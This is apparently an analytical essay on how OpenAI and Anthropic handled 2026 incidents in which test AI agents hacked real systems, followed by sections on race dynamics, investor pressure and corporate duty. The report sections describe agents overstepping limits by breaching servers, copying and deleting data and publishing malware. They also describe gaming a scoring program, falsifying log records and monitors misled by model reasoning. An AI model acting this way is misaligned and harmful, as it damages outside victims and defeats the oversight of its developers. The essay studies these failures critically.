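| 16–17 July | | Read Hugging Face's announcement of an attack and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests, and told Hugging Face and then the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly looking for a way to fool the program that scored their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

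### What happened at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

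- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It copied data and deleted records. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used one of them to get into a security company.
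- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a case that Anthropic counts separately. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took actions nobody had authorised.

Meta said that its models, too, had hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports similar disclosures from Google and says the attacks took place without the companies' knowledge. This counts against the companies on how soon they noticed, but the reports give too little information to judge Meta or Google on the other five questions.

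### Whether the companies could have foreseen it

OpenAI had reason to expect that its agents might try to get out, though it could not have known exactly how, because some of the flaws they used were unknown even to the software's maker. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to keeping AI from escaping human control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). METR had also documented dozens of earlier incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

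OpenAI had more specific warnings. On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no precautions.

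*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for raising them, but needs to improve faster. A general policy of taking concerns seriously does not explain why this one apparently changed nothing. The complaint was also about the right problem, since OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

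Other evidence against OpenAI is weaker. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had complained to leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), two critics argue that the research model met OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for hacking, which calls for extra safeguards before development continues. They based this on what the model did in the attack, which does not show what OpenAI knew beforehand.

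Anthropic also knew about the behaviour, having written in an April risk report that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles and was much more capable than earlier models. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in this effort it had overlooked its tests of models, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies expected dangerous behaviour from their models but failed to prepare for it in tests where they deliberately encouraged the models to hack.

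### Whether the precautions were proportionate

The companies had good reason to turn off the usual safeguards, because a hacking test run with them on partly measures the safeguards and may lead the company to underestimate the model. But with the safeguards off, containing the model depends almost entirely on the barrier around the test. OpenAI's barrier depended on a software store that many agents shared, using the same login. Anthropic says it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

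Better instructions would have had little downside. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if it had told them which systems were part of the exercise. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software from the company's public products. Such instructions can tell an agent to stay inside the exercise without making it worse at hacking the intended target.

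OpenAI could also have removed the impossible tasks. The test's creators had said that some might be unsolvable, and no OpenAI model ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of them may only be very hard, and a test of a new model needs hard tasks. Still, an agent that cannot succeed honestly needs a way to give up, and Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after its attempt to abort failed.

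None of these measures would have replaced a secure barrier, since Opus 4.7 carried on even when it had identified its target as real. But under Learned Hand's formula, neither company can easily defend leaving out a precaution that takes as little effort as writing a paragraph of instructions.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

OpenAI stopped the tests 55 days after one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. It had two good opportunities to act in between.

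On 27 June, responders found that agents in a hacking test were using the software store to exchange messages and to move around the network. They could have stopped the test, but the on-call staff advised against it. More than a week later, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board. OpenAI had technical control through a working off switch, but it lacked institutional control because the people with authority did not have the information.

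The decision to restart the tests is harder to excuse. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken over one of the company's internal systems. They took the system offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Two days was enough to repair the software but not to find out why the agents had attacked it. If a senior person had had to justify the restart in writing, the missing explanation would have been obvious.

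Employees cited by 杨 said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This suggests that Brockman and Stuckey could have halted the tests, but it does not show who approved the restart.

Anthropic took even longer to notice, discovering the January break-in about seven months afterwards and the earliest of the other three after about three months. It started looking only because of OpenAI's announcement. But it stopped all its hacking tests on the day its search found signs of internet access, before it had confirmed any break-in. OpenAI needed the same rule on 27 June, to stop tests when warning signs appear without waiting to confirm a break-in.

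Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of the attacks, although each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. The public library's security software removed Mythos 5's package. The research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same test, it usually continued the attack.

In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless but had never tried to conceal what they did. This is more reassuring about the models than about the company, because anyone who had read the records at the time could have caught them. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive the program that scored them, but they wrote about it openly in their reasoning, so they could have been detected too.

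### How fully and quickly they told people

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and the public on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Brockman had avoided journalists' questions about the incident and that the company had promised a technical report. The report came out 36 days after the first announcement. It includes the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, both embarrassing to the company and hard for outsiders to discover.

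OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could not have stayed silent for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

Anthropic had more opportunity to keep quiet, because the two organisations it reached before its announcement had not noticed the break-ins. It told its partner and started contacting the victims three days after identifying the incidents, and told the public three days after that.

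Anthropic's explanation of the incidents was less reliable than its account of events. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation 41 days later. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A company should announce an incident quickly but can wait to explain the cause until it has investigated.

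### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down, which suggests that it had no complete list of what it was running. It also removed the software store from its research environment and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced model and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did well in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

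The August report also includes a promise to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Confusion about those powers probably did more damage in June and July than any single software flaw, yet this part of the plan was unfinished when the report came out.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempts before they take effect. It asked outside testers to check that their environments are sealed, confirm that each task is solvable, and state the limits of the exercise as instructions. It has since resumed testing under these rules.

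Anthropic has improved its barriers more than its models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One kind of monitor would also have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour, so safety in these tests now depends heavily on them.

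### Whether limited damage and openness are enough

A more favourable reading is that the duty of control worked as it should. The companies were testing what models could do, the damage was small, and the public soon heard about the incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Some failures are inevitable with a new technology, and a company that reports them helps others avoid them.

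If people treat a company that reports an accident openly as harshly as one that hides it, the next company will have less reason to come forward. But companies also have a separate duty to prevent accidents, and openness afterward doesn't fulfill it. Testing is useful because it shows how a system fails, but a test has gone badly wrong if it harms people outside it.

OpenAI deserves little credit for the limited damage. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to destroy anything. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until eight days later. If the agents had been pursuing a more harmful goal, nobody at OpenAI could have stopped them in time.

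The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, also rejects the favourable reading. The summary of its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable systems. Later agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty as evidence that the systems will remain controllable.

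In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and neglects ordinary liability. They are right about the decisions that matter most here. OpenAI should not have restarted the tests on 7 July, and no theory of misalignment is needed to see that. But the panel also said that basic security practices had been overlooked. Its technical concern still matters, because ordinary precautions may not contain the next generation of agents.

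On this evidence, OpenAI did not meet its duty of control between late May and 20 July. Anthropic did not meet it either, because nobody was watching tests that could reach the real internet. OpenAI's failure was worse, because its staff saw the danger several times and the company carried on. Both companies did much better at telling people about the incidents afterwards.

### Where the evidence runs out

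The case against OpenAI's managers depends mostly on OpenAI's own account and on two anonymous employees. METR's investigation covered how the agents behaved, mainly from 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's response, so we cannot learn from it why staff let the test continue in June or who approved the restart. The European Commission's planned investigations of both companies may find out more. The executives' reply to the employees' emails was much worse if the employees had warned about the hacking tests in particular than if they had made a general complaint.

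Some of the technical evidence is also uncertain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on. Anthropic's conclusions about its own models also need outside checking. In September it agreed to let METR investigate, with access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

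No one knows how many incidents remain undiscovered, either. 杨 reports more than ten involving OpenAI's systems, including attempts to break into American government websites. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases. Amodei says that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which at a minimum means searching its old test records. Until a company has done that, its lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence that its systems are under control.

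## Whether competition and investors excuse a company

OpenAI's executives answered their employees' warnings about monitoring by pointing to release dates. That answer is close to an excuse almost any frontier developer could use, that if it slows down, a less careful rival will take the lead and the world will be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the problem seriously, pointing out that each company can slow only its own work, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise.

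The excuse contains three separate claims:

- Slowing would do no good, because rivals would build equally dangerous systems anyway.
- Slowing would do harm, because the new leader would be more careless.
- Slowing would cost the company more than anyone can fairly ask of it.

These claims are less consistent than they seem. If it makes no difference who leads, a company does no harm by falling behind. Only a company that is more careful than its rivals can say that the world needs it to win, so the companies that say this can't all be right.

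The excuse also covers only part of the duty, because many precautions take very little time. An engineer needs a few minutes to list the systems an agent may touch, and a board needs an afternoon to name the person who may halt a test. If OpenAI had waited another week to restart its tests in July, the delay would not have let a rival overtake it. Competition matters for precautions that cause longer delays, such as postponing a training run or holding back a finished model.

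### A race between two companies

Alder and Birch are two invented companies about to train equally powerful models. Each can wait for its safety tests or rush ahead. The scores in the table show what each company gains, and the last column gives the chance of a disaster that hurts outsiders. All the numbers are made up.

| What they do | Alder's score | Birch's score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
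| Both wait | 6 | 6 | 2% |
| Alder waits, Birch rushes | 1 | 8 | 6% |
| Alder rushes, Birch waits | 8 | 1 | 6% |
| Both rush | 3 | 3 | 10% |

If Birch waits, Alder scores 8 by rushing and 6 by waiting. If Birch rushes, Alder scores 3 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Alder therefore does better by rushing whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both rush and score 3 each, although they would have scored 6 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

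The complaint that slowing down sets a company back is true here, since Alder loses two points by waiting while Birch rushes. But the claim that slowing does no good is false, because Alder's waiting cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 6%. Slowing would do no good only if the chance stayed at 10% when one company waited, and it would do harm only if the chance rose above 10%.

The realistic numbers depend on where the danger comes from. If the first company to build a very powerful system would control everything that happened afterwards, only that company's care would matter. But in the incidents of 2026, agents from four companies broke into other organisations' computers, and a break-in by one company's agents did not make the others' agents safer. When each company's systems are a separate source of danger, a company that keeps its own under control removes one source.

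### More rivals, and what they know about each other

The excuse is most plausible when the winner takes everything. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled that case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level.

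A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and wins, the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. It does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* is more than *d*/*e*. So the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is *d*/*e* or lower. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that maximum is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity fell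 to 0.2, the same leader could be completely safe.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when the maximum capability and enmity are both 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Extra rivals make this race more dangerous because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than caution in deciding who wins. The best of many teams will probably be very capable, so it can be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

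Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that information about capability also raised the risk in their model. A small cut in safety seldom changes the winner when nobody knows who is ahead, but it decides the race between two teams that know they are nearly level, so each keeps undercutting the other. This gives companies a reason to be careful about advertising how fast they are moving, but it doesn't justify hiding failed safety tests, which are not the kind of information the model covers.

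The role of enmity is awkward for companies that use competition as an excuse, because they can raise enmity themselves. A company that tells its staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe increases enmity (*e*), and if its rivals do the same, they all cut safety further.

A leading company's safety also depends on the size of its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect racing to build the most capable AI it can control, after which it would pause and use its lead to do alignment research. But CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the model, such a small lead would add very little safety unless the companies hardly minded losing to each other.

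Real companies are in a better position than these teams. They release many models, so a company can survive losing one race. They can also talk to each other, and customers and courts can punish a company that rushes.

### When going first pays

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked at how companies might escape the dilemma in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the example of Alder and Birch:

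- **High trust.** Each company thinks the other will probably wait.
- **Shared upside.** Both gain a lot if both wait, which is the score of 6.
- **Low exposure.** A company that waits alone does not lose too much. Here it scores only 1.
- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by rushing while its rival waits. Here it scores 8.
- **Shared downside.** Both do badly if both rush, which is the score of 3.

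Alder's best decision changes if the score for rushing while the other company waits drops from 8 to 5, perhaps because customers now avoid companies that skip their tests, or because a court makes those companies pay for the damage. If Alder goes first and Birch can see it waiting, Birch scores 6 by waiting and 5 by rushing. Birch therefore waits too, and Alder scores 6 instead of 3. In the original table, Birch would have rushed and left Alder with 1.

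But Birch has to be able to see what Alder is doing. If both must decide without knowing what the other will do, Alder should wait only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to wait. If waiting alone scored 2 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to one half. A company can therefore make cooperation easier by proving that it keeps its word. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

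Askell and her co-authors also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on shared problems, accepting outside oversight and rewarding high standards. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that companies test safety jointly and pool resources, though antitrust law may deter them.

This makes it harder for a company to treat the race as outside its control. A company that lobbies against liability for careless developers helps keep the 8 where it is, so it has a poor excuse for pursuing it.

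### What the companies did after September

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 provides a partial test, because the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that the race was too fast. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace, with their governments' help. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

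He also said that slowing down would do some good now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He had seen little point in it in 2023, when models could barely act as agents. Using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis gave their support within nine hours. Altman later wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their support would otherwise look like an attempt to capture the regulators.

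Admitting embedded evaluators was the least demanding step and spread fastest, with OpenAI soon promising to do it too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. This admission is significant because he might have used the lack of either as an excuse.

There was less sign of any company slowing down. On 29 September the companies of all five men, including Zuckerberg's, signed the White House accord. The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI "more persistent, capable and independent", in Basu's words. On 29 November, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement. None of this proves bad faith, since the endorsements were vague and outsiders might not see some slowing. But a company can't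 cite its agreement with an essay as evidence that it has slowed down.

Anthropic publicly went further than its rivals. It put off the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and it postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Its investors might not have expected it to slow down this much on its own. A month earlier, in October, it had filed a registration statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read as ruling out unilateral pacing beyond hosting evaluators.

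The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, however. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. He suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait before new models may help with research, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continued the practice.

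So six weeks may be a long time commercially and still do little to postpone the danger. But the delay is useful if Anthropic's security work during those weeks makes the weights harder to steal, because that makes the world safer whether or not OpenAI also waits.

A leading AI company that slows down may slow its competitors too. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that developers of open models outside the United States depend partly on progress at American companies, so a coordinated American slowdown could hold them back, though the essay calls this speculation. If it is right, the company in front has the least reason to think that slowing down is futile, because its competitors' progress depends partly on its own.

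China is the hardest case, because an American company has no influence over a Chinese rival's safety tests. Amodei accepts that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead. That limit doesn't excuse not slowing down at all. He thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

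Lifland is much less optimistic. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, no company can solve the problem by slowing down on its own. But a company's own precautions may still be worthwhile. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

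### If someone worse would build it

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with much more zeal. Williams used the story to question a moral theory that looks only at results, because it seems to make George's own convictions irrelevant.

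Many people would still think that George may take the job. But the argument for taking it depends on his working more slowly than the other chemist. If he works just as hard to keep up with a rival laboratory, he loses that justification. Similarly, the belief that rivals are worse might justify a careful company in joining the race, but it can't justify becoming as careless as they are.

The argument is harder to dismiss when a delay might let a rival take the lead. In a simple example, only the leader's system matters and a careful company is ahead. Releasing its model now carries a 4% chance of disaster. Waiting would cut its own model's risk to 3%, but a rival whose model carries an 8% risk might take the lead. Waiting lowers the overall risk if the rival's chance of taking the lead is below 20%, and raises it if the chance is higher.

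A company that relies on this argument should therefore be able to estimate how likely it is to lose the lead, how much more dangerous the rival is, and how much the delay would improve safety. It should show these estimates to someone with no stake in the answer, because nearly every company considers itself cautious. Few companies have tried to make the case this way.

Amodei has a broader reason for competing, which he calls the "race to the top". He means that a successful company can show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on others to copy them. The phrase does not refer to building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In his November essay, he writes that after a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested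 in the practice.

OpenAI promised to adopt embedded evaluators following Anthropic's example, which fits this account well. It is harder to know how often this happens. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, points out that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because regulators were putting pressure on all the companies. CA23, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

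Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is pushing others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works to some extent.

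Nobody has measured how much extra influence a company gains by being first, or how much doing so speeds up its rivals. Until somebody does, the race to the top is a decent argument for having a careful company near the front, but a weak one for releasing a particular model early, because rivals can copy good practices only if the company follows them under pressure.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

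Some companies have written the excuse of competition into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

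Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar term in a footnote. If another company passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

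Anthropic has since gone further by replacing its original promise to pause, on the grounds that it cannot commit to the strictest measures alone.

Publishing these terms is better than secretly planning to do the same thing. OpenAI's conditions are also stricter than they sound, because a company that applied them faithfully could rarely loosen its safeguards much. The reasoning behind the terms makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, refusing the same help elsewhere may protect few people.

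The risk that a rival will lose control of its system does not excuse a company from controlling its own, because the second system adds to the danger. If two companies each run a system with an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 4%. Each company therefore nearly doubles the risk that the other would create alone, even if it calls its own contribution small.

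Such terms can also let the least careful company set the starting point for everyone else's standards. Birch relaxes a safeguard, Alder responds by relaxing its own a little less, and Birch then cites Alder's change when it relaxes another. Both can truthfully say that they were only responding to a change in the market.

A better way for a company to make its rules depend on rivals is to promise a minimum standard that holds whatever they do, and offer to wait longer if they also wait. That encourages cooperation without making anyone's safety depend on the least careful company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking whether any given power to stop a system would hold "if competitors continued". If it would not, outsiders should not count on it as a safeguard under competitive pressure, when they will most need one.

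### What investors were told

Anthropic's legal form makes it difficult to believe managers who say that their shareholders would not let them slow down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh profit against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since October 2025.

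Public benefit corporation status lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. If a company's AI agent wrecks a hospital's servers, the hospital cannot sue under that law on the ground that the directors put profit first.

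Control of the company matters more. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. This limits the trust's ability to restrain the founders, but it also means they can't easily blame outside shareholders for their decisions.

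Investors were also warned. Anthropic said in a leaked draft of its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. It also told investors in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). People who bought shares after these warnings have little reason to feel cheated by a delay.

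The warnings are less useful to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. On that reading, the filing gives investors reason to expect recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to slow down.

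Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later, the company announced a delay to its latest AI model. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays. Some may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors might have reacted worse to a longer delay. Still, they did not punish this delay, which counts against the claim that they will punish every one.

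Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying the listing avoids some pressure from public markets, but OpenAI still depends on private investors. Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay that price expect very large profits, and OpenAI may need them again for its next funding round.

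### The bills already agreed

Contracts for computing power create the more serious financial pressure. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in early November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. An amendment on 10 November raised the commitments to $900.9 billion.

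Of Anthropic's compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, so it needs to grow quickly or keep raising money.

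Anthropic can get out of some of these deals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or about 24% of the original total, is subject to conditions or rights of termination. Most of the rest is presumably much harder to get out of.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors who have committed this much money have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. They are right that the contracts create a strong incentive to move fast, but a contract to buy computing power does not require a company to train a more dangerous model with it. Anthropic can use the same machines to serve customers with its existing models, or to test new ones for longer.

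Anthropic can also afford some delay. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the share offering. Losing all revenue for six weeks, which the earlier example put at $7.85 billion, would use up only 6% of that. It might not be able to afford a delay of several years. But on these figures, Anthropic can't yet claim that a delay its safety team is likely to request would ruin it.

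### Pressure a company took on by choice

Even if the bills did threaten to ruin a company, they would not excuse it, because it signed the contracts itself. If a haulage firm promises deliveries that its drivers can make only by speeding, and one of them hits a pedestrian, the promise does not excuse the firm. The pedestrian never agreed to the contract, so the firm could not sign away the pedestrian's safety.

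English criminal law has a similar rule about threats. Someone who commits a crime because of a threat of death or serious injury can sometimes plead duress. But in *Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords held that people lose this defence if they chose to associate with criminals and should have foreseen that they might face such threats. Duress is never a defence to murder, even for someone who did nothing to invite the threat.

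The reason behind the rule also applies to AI companies, even though they are not criminal gangs and their contracts are lawful. People who knowingly enter a position where they will be under pressure to harm others are responsible for entering it. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders have grappled with the risks and benefits since Anthropic began, and he names commercial incentives as a cause of a race to the bottom. The heads of the other companies have heard the same warnings for years, so none of these leaders can say that the pressure surprised them.

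A company may have good reason to take investors' money, since training a frontier model requires a great deal of it and a careful company without such a model would have little influence over the others. But taking the money makes the company responsible for keeping the pressure that comes with it at a level the company can resist, just as a doctor who has good reason to work a long shift must still stop operating when too tired to do it safely.

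Competition is different, since no company chose to have rivals. A company can reasonably consider them when choosing between two schedules that are both safe enough. It may also have to consider them if there is good evidence that its delay would put a much more dangerous system in the lead. But a company with billions at stake should not judge that evidence itself, and it should not run a system it cannot control merely because a rival might.

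A company should therefore plan for delay before it signs contracts. It can ask suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries, tell lenders which safety results would stop a training run, and keep enough cash to last through the delay. At Anthropic's current rate, six months of computing commitments cost about $35 billion, roughly a quarter of what it had on hand before its shares went on sale.

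## What governments owe, and what companies owe when the law is weak

A company that has planned for delay cannot make its rivals wait. Governments can, but few have. If its country has weak rules, a frontier developer might argue that public safety is the government's job, and if the rules are stronger, that it has done everything the law requires.

### Protect, respect, remedy

Oil, mining and clothing companies relied on both arguments long before AI companies did. The political scientist John Ruggie answered them in the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the United Nations Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011. Under them, states must use effective laws and courts to protect people from abuse by others, including companies. Companies must respect people's rights, which means avoiding violations and dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims must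 be able to get a remedy from a court or the company.

According to the commentary on Principle 11, a company's responsibility exists whether or not governments are able or willing to meet their own obligations, and it exists "over and above compliance" with national law. Weak law therefore does not excuse a company, and obeying the law may not be enough.

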